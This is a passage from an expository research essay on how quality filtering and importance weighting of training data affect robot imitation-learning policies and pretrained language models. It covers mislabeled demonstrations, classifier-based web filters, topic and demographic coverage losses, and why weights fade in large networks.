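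Selecting whole trajectories still discards good segments along with bad ones. RA-BC can avoid that, but its rule doesn't ensure that the remaining segments cover every part of the task. Scoring segments and then checking how much weight remains on each behavior, as in the audit described earlier, could combine the advantages of both approaches.

### Dropping sound movements with bad labels

In most filtering experiments, the dropped demonstrations are worse than the rest, so it's hard to separate the benefit of removing bad examples from the harm of having fewer. Holk, Takanami and colleagues came closer to separating them in *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026). They took recordings in which the robot's movements were fine and gave 30% of them the wrong instruction. For example, a recording of a robot picking up a mug might be labeled as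 putting it down. Their method flags recordings whose video and movements resemble those of a different task, and the developer can then drop these recordings or correct their labels.

They tested both options on 1,260 demonstrations of a robot looking at, driving to, picking up and placing a mug or a piece of paper. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts per stage.

| Training data | Focus | Navigate | Pick up | Place | Average |
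|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with wrong labels | 95% | 85% | 65% | 50% | 73.8% |
| Suspected errors dropped | 100% | 100% | 75% | 40% | 78.8% |
| Suspected errors relabeled | 100% | 100% | 95% | 65% | 90.0% |

Filtering helped on average but made placement worse. Holk and colleagues explain this as a loss of coverage. Placing an object takes fine control, and the dropped recordings contained good examples of it. The explanation is plausible, and the relabeling results fit it. That policy learned from the same movements with corrected labels and did better at both picking up and placing.

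Placement fell only from 10 successes to 8, which could easily be chance. A different filter in the same experiment raised placement to 60% and lowered picking up to 45%. The evidence that relabeling works better than dropping is somewhat stronger, with 72 successes in 80 attempts for relabeling and 63 in 80 for dropping. The experiment gives reasonable support for repairing a recording where possible, but it can't show that filtering specifically harms placement.

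Holk and colleagues' simulations also show that an ordinary test can miss a change in behavior. On one set of tasks, filtering out incorrect labels lowered the success rate from 86% to 83%, but the policy could often guess the task from the objects in front of it without using the instruction. When they kept the scenes the same and asked for a different object, the unfiltered policy succeeded 15% of the time and the filtered one 31%, so filtering had made the policy better at following instructions.

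### Does weighting make policies worse at recovering?

In the same way, a policy can get worse at recovering from slips without its success rate falling. None of these studies measured how often a policy recovers before and after preference weighting, and no other published study appears to have done so.

Some indirect evidence suggests that weighting doesn't eliminate recovery. A policy trained with RA-BC produced the successful shirt-folding run mentioned earlier, in which the robot struggled with misgrasps at the start. Flattening a crumpled shirt also tends to involve some back-and-forth, and the policy weighted with SARM managed it in 8 of 12 attempts. But this policy started from π0, which may already have been able to retry a grasp. A policy trained from scratch on the same weighted data would not start with that ability.

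A made-up example shows why the success rate isn't enough. Suppose a policy trained with equal weights slips in 40% of its attempts and recovers from half of these slips, so it succeeds 80% of the time. A weighted policy slips in 10% of attempts but never recovers, so it succeeds 90% of the time. If the robot then has to fold a more slippery fabric that adds 40 percentage points to both slip rates, the policy trained with equal weights slips in 80% of attempts and succeeds in 60%, while the weighted policy slips in 50% and succeeds in 50%.

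To find out whether this happens, researchers could run a recovery test like RoboRecover on policies that differ only in how their training data was weighted. They could start each policy from the same set of slips, such as a sleeve half out of the gripper or a shirt bunched up on one side, and count how often it recovers. Twelve attempts would be too few. If weighting cut the recovery rate from 60% to 30%, a study would need about 42 starts per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. Researchers should also train each policy several times, since a single run might produce a policy that is unusually good or bad at recovering.

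## What has quality filtering done to language models?

Filters for web text can be far stricter than those roboticists use. Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filtered version, keeps about 1% of the archive. That 1% is still 3.8 trillion tokens, so a developer can discard nearly everything and have enough left for many training runs.

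### Likeness to a reference set

The usual method is classifier-based filtering:

1. Choose a small set of reference texts, such as Wikipedia articles.
2. Train a classifier to tell the reference texts from random web pages.
3. Score every web page by the probability the classifier gives that it is a reference text.
4. Keep the highest-scoring pages.

The score measures likeness to the reference set, which is only a cousin of human preference. Nobody compares two pages and picks the better one. People's preferences enter only through the choice of reference texts. One popular set, OpenWebText, consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted at least three times, as Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) explain in *What Are They Filtering Out?*

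*DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced DCLM-Baseline, compared several kinds of filter and got the best results from a very simple classifier. The classifier's reference texts were answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and a collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations, so a page can score well because it sounds like a chatbot. The filter behind another dataset, FineWeb-Edu, is closer to a preference score because it is a small model trained to reproduce a large language model's ratings of how educational each page is.

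Scoring documents by their likeness to a reference set can also reward irrelevant features. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026), the reference documents were shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier learned to favor short pages.

### The benefit at limited compute

Filtering clearly helps when a developer can train on only a small part of the available text. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens each, chosen from the same 200 billion. The filters therefore changed only which text each model was trained on. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

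| Test | No quality filter | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school science (ARC-Easy) | 62.2 | 71.9 | 71.4 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 30.3 | 34.3 | 33.4 |
| Everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 57.5 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 71.3 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| Average of nine tests | 51.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |

The FineWeb-Edu filter raised scores in science by almost ten points and lowered them on everyday scenes and physical common sense by about a point. This is roughly what one would expect from a filter that selects educational text.

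Wettig, Lo and colleagues also checked how much of the gain came from choosing better pages and how much from changing the mix of topics and formats. They sorted pages by topic and format, then built a training set with the same mix as the filtered one, but without using the quality scores to choose pages. This kept up to 84% of the FineWeb-Edu filter's gain, so most of that filter's benefit came from changing the mix, for example by including more science and academic writing. Matching the DCLM filter's mix worked considerably less well, so that filter must select for something besides topic and format.

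The benefit of filtering can also be measured in compute saved. Researchers count training compute in arithmetic operations, roughly six per parameter per training token. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 500 models and selected pages by their similarity to questions from the benchmarks' training sets, not the test questions. Models trained on the selected pages reached the same average score as models trained on unfiltered data with about a fifth of the compute.

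The saving varied widely by task. On one collection of web text, it was a factor of 10.4 for grade-school science but only 1.8 for a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues suggest that selection helps most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents. A filter can find pages about photosynthesis, but examples of pronoun use are spread across nearly every page.

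### Why filtered text doesn't match the reference set

It would be natural to think that a filter works by making the training data more like the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues show that this is mostly wrong, and the reason is in the classifier's arithmetic. A perfect classifier, trained on equal numbers of reference texts and web pages, gives page x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

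where p_ref and p_web are the page's probabilities in the reference set and on the web. The ranking depends only on the ratio p_ref/p_web. A page scores high if it is common in the reference set *and* rare on the web.

The table illustrates quality filtering on a made-up web with four kinds of page. The last three columns give the makeup of the data kept at different cutoffs.

| Kind of page | Share of reference set | Share of web | Ratio | Top 1% | Top 6% | Top 36% |
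|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 20% | 1% | 20 | 100% | 17% | 3% |
| Encyclopedia articles | 30% | 5% | 6 | 0% | 83% | 14% |
| News | 45% | 30% | 1.5 | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Advertisements | 5% | 64% | 0.08 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As filtering gets stricter, the data first moves closer to the reference set and then further away, and no cutoff reproduces it. To match the reference set, a developer would have to replace 59% of the unfiltered data. That share falls to 38% when only the top 36% of the data is kept, then rises to 53% for the top 6% and 80% for the top 1%.

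Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on the top-scoring part of a 32-trillion-token collection, using several reference sets. Scores on a grade-school science benchmark generally rose as the filter became stricter, though they dipped at the strictest settings when the reference set was mathematical web pages. But the loss on the reference set fell at first and then rose, except when the reference set was the science benchmark. With two of the reference sets, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the reference texts worse than models trained with no filter.

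To find out which reference texts the models got worse at predicting, they divided one reference set into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter got stricter, the models became steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one, which consists of reference texts that look like ordinary web pages. In the made-up example, the bottom tenth would be the few advertisements in the reference set and some of its news articles.

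A method that does aim to match the reference set had the opposite result. When the reference set was a broad collection of instructions and answers, the method produced models that predicted those texts better but did worse on the benchmark. In another experiment, the researchers used a filter to build a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set scored 50.1% on grade-school science, while one trained on web text that a second filter selected for similarity to the set scored 53.8%.

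Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering works mainly by removing bad text. This explains the gains from loose filters well, but probably not all the gains from strict ones. In the example, the advertisements are gone by the time the filter keeps 36%, and anything stricter removes news and encyclopedia articles. In the real experiments, benchmark scores often kept rising at very strict cutoffs, and the researchers' plots show the selected text moving closer to the benchmarks. Some of the gain must come from this shift, which is useful if the benchmark covers what the model will have to do but is otherwise a bias.

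They also trained models on pages from separate score bands. A model trained on pages with middling scores predicted the top 5% of pages better than a model trained on that top 5%. They suggest the middling pages may be more diverse. They advise using filters to remove bad data at scale, not to select a tiny "golden" subset.

### How strict should a filter be?

Gao (2021) had already warned against strict filters in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*. The developers of GPT-3 had discarded about 98.7% of their web documents in 2020, and Gao tested whether that much filtering was wise. Gao built 40-gigabyte training sets with filters that discarded between 41% and 93% of documents, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each. Because the sets were the same size, a model trained on strictly filtered text couldn't do worse just because it had less text.

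As filtering increased, average accuracy over 13 tasks rose and then fell. On almost every task, the most heavily filtered data did not produce the best model. Gao attributed this to Goodhart's law, because filtering had turned likeness to the reference set from a measure of quality into a target.

Gao then tested the explanation with a second classifier, which measured how much of each training set resembled books. As filtering became stricter, the share of book-like text stayed about level until the filter had discarded 60% of documents, and then dropped sharply. If the filter recognized quality in general, that share should have risen, because junk doesn't resemble books. Text resembling biomedical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. The filter favored pages like those that Reddit users share, which include few biomedical abstracts.

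The best cutoff may also depend on how much compute the developer has. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues compared keeping 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the tokens, and fitted a formula for the best percentage to keep when the developer spends C operations on a model of the best size for that budget:

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

This gives about 4% for 10²⁰ operations and 13% for 10²². Every tenfold increase in compute raises the share by a factor of 1.8. Their explanation is that small models need clean data, while larger ones can learn from noisier but more diverse text. When they held model size fixed and only trained longer, the best cutoff loosened much more slowly.

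I would not rely on the exact formula.

 

Nait Saada and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found no clear trend once they allowed for noise. They suspect the difference comes from extrapolation in the other study.

A simpler reason to loosen filters as compute grows is that strict ones leave too little text. Keeping 10% of the collection used by Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues leaves 630 billion tokens, while production models train on more than 15 trillion. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues likewise expect the small size of heavily filtered datasets to become a practical constraint. A developer who runs out of text has to repeat pages, and the benefit of repetition diminishes after about four passes.

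### When no filter wins

Mohri and colleagues studied filtering when compute is plentiful but text is limited. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two very common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
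| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these three filters and similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also pass a duplicate check and the quality classifier | 2.1% |

Models of several sizes were trained on each version, for anywhere from a short run to many passes over the same text. Each model's score was its average loss on three collections of fairly clean text, including FineWeb-Edu.

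Models with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the first four filtered versions, and longer training showed no sign of changing that. With 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the unfiltered sample eventually did better than those trained on any of the five filtered versions. The best result overall came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on unfiltered data, even though the test measured how well models predict the kind of text that filters are supposed to favor.

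The DCLM-Baseline version did worse than the unfiltered sample and the looser filters even when Mohri and colleagues gave it 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had. They increased the amount because 2.1% of the sample is only 14 million tokens, which could by itself have explained a poor result. DCLM-Baseline is the only one of the five that uses a quality score, so the experiment is better evidence about filtering in general than about any particular scorer.

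The researchers then added two kinds of junk: strings of random letters and web pages with their words shuffled. Both made the smallest model worse. But for a model with 330 million parameters, adding several times the original sample in shuffled pages improved the results after enough training. A shuffled page still shows which words belong together, such as "France" and "Paris". However, the model got worse at predicting the first word of a document, where nothing yet indicates whether the page is shuffled.

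A simple mathematical model in the same paper suggests why size matters. In it, the data mix several tasks, some useful and some not, and the input always reveals which task an example belongs to. A linear model of rank r can represent r independent patterns. If the tasks together require ρ patterns, with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_ρ, the lowest possible error above the unavoidable noise is

σ²_(r+1) + … + σ²_ρ

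A small model can't learn every pattern, so patterns from junk can displace patterns from good text. Once r reaches ρ, the sum is zero and the junk does no harm.

### How far away is the crossover?

Larger collections of text need more compute before the unfiltered version outperforms the filtered one. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample to beat the best RefinedWeb result, three passes over a 2-billion-token sample, and ten over a 10-billion-token sample. Larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, needed fewer passes.

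Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens in two ways, one with a fixed number of tokens per parameter and one with four passes over the data. In both cases, the crossover with RefinedWeb would come near 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the compute they estimate for the largest current training runs (around 5 × 10²⁶). With four passes, it would also take a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

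The projection could be off by a lot, because it extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large, and small samples contain fewer duplicates than the full crawl. Filtering is still worthwhile for developers with today's budgets, but the reasons for a strict filter get weaker as models grow.

The experiments also left out much of how developers now build models. They used only dense models, in which every parameter takes part in every prediction, and included no post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The web text dated from before 2023, when less of the web was AI-generated.

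### Poor text and false text

Random letters don't harm a large model because they are easy to recognize as random. False statements in good prose are harder to recognize, and Mohri and colleagues expect that a model of any size would learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if it trained on enough pages containing that claim.

They give a condition for when a filter helps with this. Suppose a fraction P of the relevant text has the right answer, and the filter keeps a share t of the true text and a share f of the false text. The fraction with the right answer is then

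tP / (tP + f(1 − P))

which is higher than P only if f is smaller than t. If 90% of the text is right, a filter that keeps half of the true text and a tenth of the false text raises this to 98%. One that keeps 1% of the true text and 5% of the false text lowers it to 64%. A filter for polished writing could easily do the second if the false pages are well written.

To see how common false text is, the researchers searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the right answer. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1 in astronomy, biology and medical genetics, and the researchers found no contradicting pages in world religions. This is reassuring for textbook facts with distinctive keywords, but the check was small, and false text could be much more common in subjects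 that people argue about online.

The distinction matters for robots too. A clumsy demonstration can begin from the same camera image as a good one, and then nothing in the input marks it as clumsy, so it is more like the page about Copenhagen than like random letters. The success of training language models on unfiltered web text is therefore weak evidence that a large robot policy could safely learn from unfiltered demonstrations.

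### Whose mentions do filters remove?

Some filters aim to remove harmful text rather than low-quality text. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters of both kinds on samples from Common Crawl, using about 128,000 mentions of people per sample. They looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. The origin category "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonized countries and minorities such as African Americans.

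| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of obscene words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of hate-speech terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier (Jigsaw data) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Likeness to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Likeness to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

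The harm filters generally removed women's mentions at higher rates than men's, and the two quality filters did the reverse. But the harm filters had little overall effect. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the obscene-word list, the strictest harm filter, was applied. Filtering for similarity to OpenWebText raised their share to 24.7%.

The losses are more noticeable within particular groups. Among mentions of Western women, the harm filters most often removed those of pornographic actors, although this is not one of the most common occupations in the unfiltered text. The developer may want such text removed, but a word list can't distinguish pornography from a news report about the industry.

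Quality filters are no substitute for harm filters. The one based on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the harm filters had flagged. (Removing toxic text isn't always an advantage either, since some toxic data in pretraining can make toxic behavior easier to remove later.)

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured the text but did not train any models on it. Their method covers only people with a Wikidata entry, so it can't show what happens to text by or about anyone else.

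### Average loss can hide a loss of coverage

Most of these results are averages, which rare topics barely affect. If a filter lowers a model's loss by 0.05 on 99.9% of text and raises it by 2 on a rare topic that makes up the other 0.1%, the average loss still falls by 0.048. But on that topic, the model gives the right next word about a seventh of the probability it did before.

Several studies have measured the topics that remain in filtered text. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), whose *CuraWeb* dataset is selected for diversity as well as quality, sorted web pages into 26 broad topics and calculated the entropy of the distribution. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of topics, which is 21.7 for Common Crawl, 19.8 for DCLM and 13.3 for FineWeb-Edu. With 105 finer topics, DCLM is more even than the raw crawl, at 70 effective topics against 60. Strict filtering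 therefore doesn't have to narrow the range of topics, although filtering for educational text clearly does.

Rules can also remove topics by accident. Li and colleagues point out that a common rule against pages with too few letters, meant to catch garbled text, also discards pages full of mathematical formulas. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), a quality filter for Romanian increased the share of pages about food, while a filter for English reduced it. This difference probably reflects the filters rather than the quality of food writing in each language.

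*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of how filtering affects text from different groups of people and places. It used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to identify who wrote the text that ten filters remove. One widely used set of rules removed 16% of pages from counselors' sites and 42% from jewelry designers' sites. By region, the removal rates ranged from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. The study also found that some quality classifiers act like topic filters, and that filters for English can fail to recognize English text from countries where most people speak another language.

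There is less evidence about dialects. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) applied a copy of GPT-3's filter to articles from American high school newspapers to see how the filter treats writing from richer and poorer areas. Lucy and colleagues cite it as evidence that filters can disfavor text by minorities. Neither study trained a model to see whether it handled those ways of writing less well.

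Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues selected text for its similarity to ten standard benchmarks, and the model trained on it came first on those ten. On 39 other benchmarks it scored 44.2, while a model trained on text selected with the DCLM filter scored 46.3. A developer who looked only at the ten standard benchmarks would have chosen the first model, even though its skills were narrower.

The table shows what the main studies measured.

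| Study | In trained models | In the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mohri and colleagues | Average loss, a few benchmarks | Truth of pages in four subjects |
| Nait Saada and colleagues | Benchmarks, loss on reference texts | Likeness to benchmarks |
| Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues | 49 benchmarks | Overlap between selections |
| Gao | 13 benchmarks | Share of book-like and biomedical text |
| Stranisci and Hardmeier | Nothing | Mentions by gender and origin |
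| Lucy and colleagues | Nothing | Topics, occupations and regions |

Gao comes closest to connecting the two columns. As the filter got stricter, biomedical text began to disappear, and soon afterwards accuracy on questions about biomedical research fell suddenly. This result covers one topic in one set of fairly small models, but it is what one would expect if a model loses a skill when the corresponding topic disappears from its data. None of these studies made the same comparison for a dialect.

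## Does a weight still matter to a large neural network?

A filter gives the examples it discards a weight of zero. Giving them a small positive weight instead can affect a neural network quite differently. A large network sometimes ends up almost the same as if all examples had been weighted equally, though sometimes a modest cut in weight removes a whole topic from what the model learns.

The policy in the earlier example learns only how far from the cuff to close the gripper. If half the demonstrations use 3 cm, on thin shirts, and half use 5 cm, on thick ones, training with squared error and equal weights settles on 4 cm. If the thin-shirt demonstrations each have nine times the weight, it settles on 3.2 cm. This policy can't fit both groups, so the weights determine which errors it makes. The result is a weighted average, so the arithmetic of survey weighting applies directly.

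If the policy instead has a separate number for each fabric, it can fit both groups exactly, and with enough training it will do so at any positive weights. The weights affect only how long this takes. A group with a hundredth of the weight takes a hundred times as long. If a group's weight is zero, its number stays at its starting value.

Statisticians would call the one-number policy misspecified, meaning that no setting of its number is right for all the data. Kimura and Hino (2024) note in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* that classical results favor weighting specifically for models with a fixed set of parameters. Large networks often have enough parameters to fit every training example, which makes them more like the two-number policy.

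### Two groups that a line can separate

Classifiers need a slightly different argument, because cross-entropy never reaches zero. It keeps falling as the model becomes more confident.

Suppose a classifier reads one number x, which describes how firmly the gripper holds a sleeve, and chooses between folding and regrasping. It has one training example of folding, at x = 1, and one of regrasping, at x = −1. Its score is ax + b, and a positive score means "fold." An example's margin m is its score, with the sign reversed for the regrasp, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Let the loss be w · exp(−m), which behaves like weighted cross-entropy once the margin is large. Starting from a = b = 0 and taking very small steps, gradient descent gives each example a margin of

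m = ln(1 + 2wt)

where t is the number of steps times the step size. Both margins grow forever, but the gap between them approaches the logarithm of the ratio of the weights. For a ratio of 10 to 1 the gap is 2.3, which matters less and less as the margins grow. The boundary between the two decisions therefore drifts toward the midpoint, where equal weights would have put it from the start.

The table shows how far the boundary lies from the midpoint toward the regrasp example when the fold has a weight of 1. At 100%, the boundary lies on the regrasp example.

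| Training time t | Regrasp weight 0.1 | Regrasp weight 0.001 | Regrasp dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 99% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 75% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 9% | 31% | 100% |

Early on, a weight of 0.001 is nearly the same as dropping the example. Later it isn't.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, study linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate. They prove that if the weights stay between fixed positive limits, training approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. Its position depends on where those examples are, not on their weights. Training approaches it slowly, with the remaining error shrinking in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps. Weights that favor the examples nearest the boundary can speed this up, but preference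 weights could easily slow it down if the hardest cases to tell apart are recoveries with low scores.

When the groups overlap, no boundary separates them perfectly, and Xu and colleagues show that the weights then determine the solution on the overlapping part.

Behavior cloning often uses squared error. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, with this loss, a sufficiently wide network ends with nearly the same predictions at any weights above zero. The argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than examples. Every update is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so the parameters can move only in the directions those inputs span. Only one solution that these updates can reach fits all the data, so training ends at that solution even if the weights change how it gets there.

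In that case, the policy would eventually learn low-weight regrasps, which would be useful, but it would also learn low-weight fumbles.

### What happened in real networks

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already seen the effect in experiments. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs. Early in training, the weights clearly changed how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), that number had no clear relation to the weights. The same happened when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to detect whether two sentences have the same meaning.

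The differently weighted models also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison is a little unfair because each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks, but it gives no sign that the weights still mattered.

The effect of the weights faded slowly. BERT needed more than 100 epochs to settle under the more extreme weights. Developers typically fine-tune it for only three or four, so they would still have seen the weights affect the model.

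L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. The two-example classifier suggests why. For a given slope a, its best boundary is ln(weight ratio)/(2a) from the midpoint, and this shift vanishes only if a can grow without limit. If a penalty holds a at 3, a ratio of 10 to 1 permanently shifts the boundary 38% of the way from the midpoint to the regrasp. But the effect of a weight then also depends on the strength of the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose a penalty that gives the intended effect. Zhai and colleagues add that the weights still lose their effect unless the penalty is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse.

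Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, also preserved some of the effect, though Byrd and Lipton couldn't explain exactly how. According to *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), weights also have more influence under losses that fall more slowly than cross-entropy as the margin grows.

### Why weights work if training stops early

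Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. Without loss weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the rare digits from each other only at step 183. With loss weights that made up for the imbalance, it did well on all four digits by step 70.

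Their explanation uses a simplified model in which the time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the data. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the last distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the first. Suitable weights reduce that factor to at most √2, however large R is. Training eventually reaches the same solution with or without the weights.

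Preference weights can also slow the learning of rare behaviors. Suppose a dataset has two common behaviors and two kinds of recovery, and the recoveries make up 2% of the frames, so R is 49. In the same simplified model, learning to tell the recoveries apart takes 7 times as long as learning to tell the common behaviors apart. With the weights from the earlier recovery example, 0.1 for recoveries and 0.8 for common behaviors, it takes 56 times as long. A developer who stops training when the average loss levels off could easily stop before the model learns to distinguish the recoveries.

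The calculation should not be taken too literally, because the model uses squared error, replaces the network's internal processing with freely adjustable numbers for each example, and describes progress only on training data.

### Dropping examples, drawing them and scaling their loss

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) compared weighting training examples with dropping some of them, using a network trained to classify celebrities in photographs as blond or not blond. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a network can do well by using "male" as a sign of "not blond."

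Weights that gave all four combinations of sex and hair color equal influence worked tolerably well in the smallest network, which misclassified 26% of the images in the group it did worst on. The largest networks misclassified over 60% of their worst group. When the researchers instead dropped images at random until the four groups were the same size, a large network misclassified only 15% of its worst group, even though it trained on 3.4% of the data.

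"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" suggests that large networks tend toward solutions that require memorizing few examples. A network classifying hair color can use sex as a shortcut and memorize the few blond men. Once it fits those examples, giving them more weight doesn't change how many it has to memorize. But if blond men are as common as the other groups, the shortcut has too many exceptions.

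A preference filter could create such a shortcut by removing most of the regrasps. "Keep folding" would then be right for nearly every remaining frame, and the policy would have only a few exceptions to memorize. Dropping examples therefore has a strong effect, but whether it helps or harms depends on which ones are removed.

Drawing examples in proportion to their weights falls somewhere in between. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), drawing and dropping did about equally well when the researchers stopped training at the best point, averaging 78.4% and 78.8% accuracy on the worst group across four datasets. But dropping kept its accuracy better in long training runs. One reason could be that a short run leaves out many low-weight examples. An example with a tenth of the average weight has a 90% chance of never being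 drawn in one epoch's worth of draws. After 30 epochs' worth, that chance is 5%, so the network has seen almost all the examples the weights were meant to play down.

Drawing and scaling the loss push the model in the same direction on average, but scaling makes the individual steps noisier. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, show how this can ruin training. In their example, the loss has two low points, and the better one belongs to a group that should count for 60% but supplies only 10% of the data. Each of its examples therefore has a weight of 6. Near that low point, only this group's examples move the model. At a step size of 0.5, an example with a weight of 1 would halve the distance to the low point, but one with a weight of 6 overshoots and lands twice as far away on the other side. The squared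 distance grows by 30% per step on average, and the model escapes to the worse low point. If the developer draws the group 60% of the time instead, the squared distance shrinks by 45% per step. (A step size below a third would also cure this particular instability.)

*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the noise added by scaling losses that is the same as Kish's design effect for those weights. One of the paper's translation models had 56 million sentence pairs for Czech and 600,000 for Romanian. Raising Romanian from 1% of the total weight to 29% gives a design effect of 8.3, so a batch with scaled losses is roughly as noisy as one an eighth of its size. Drawing Romanian sentences more often avoids that noise and trained the models faster, but in a similar experiment with French, heavy repetition made the model overfit the Romanian sentences. Given enough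 steps, both methods reached the same validation loss.

### Models that can't fit everything

A language model in pretraining usually sees most of its text once or a few times and can't memorize all of it, so weights should matter more there. They can matter far more than survey arithmetic implies.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies and tested how many of the biographical facts the models could recall. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the mix, but 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. A weight of 0.64 on the biographies would be enough to turn the 40% mix into the 30% one, yet it would barely change the effective sample size given by Kish's formula.

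Longer training didn't help much. A smaller model still recalled almost nothing at a share of 20%, even after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. The researchers argue that a model with limited capacity does best by storing whatever reduces its average loss most for the space it takes up, so it doesn't store a rare fact until that fact's share passes a threshold. Larger models have lower thresholds, which fits the finding of Mohri and colleagues that junk text harms small models much more than large ones.

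In this situation, dropping some examples can help a model learn part of a topic it would otherwise miss. When Gu and colleagues discarded some invented biographies at random and repeated the others more often, the model remembered more people in total. These biographies are an extreme case, since learning about one person doesn't help the model learn about another, but the researchers saw a similar jump when models learned to calculate the slope of a line.

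### Which case applies to a robot?

Chen, Yu and colleagues trained their shirt-folding policies on about 6% of the available frames, less than one pass, so the effect of the weights had no time to fade. Fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations, as in the TOPReward experiments, can involve many passes. The TOPReward weights never reach zero, so in principle a long enough run could cancel their effect. The weighted policies still did better on all six tasks, which suggests that this hadn't happened yet. Training the same policies for several different lengths would show whether the advantage shrinks.

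Most of the experiments in which weights lost their effect involved classifiers with one right answer per input. For robot policies and language models, the same situation can have several good continuations. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) shows that in such cases, training makes simple language models match the relative frequencies of the continuations. By that logic, a weight would have a lasting effect. If a robot continues folding from some state in 80 recordings and regrasps in 20, a weight of 0.1 on the regrasps would lower their probability from 20% to 2.4%, and more training would not restore it.

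However, this requires the situations to be identical, and two camera images almost never are. A large enough network could memorize the action that goes with each image. Byrd and Lipton tested a similar case by giving 5% of their cat and dog photographs the wrong label. Similar-looking photographs could then have different labels, but the network still fitted them all, and the weights still made little difference.

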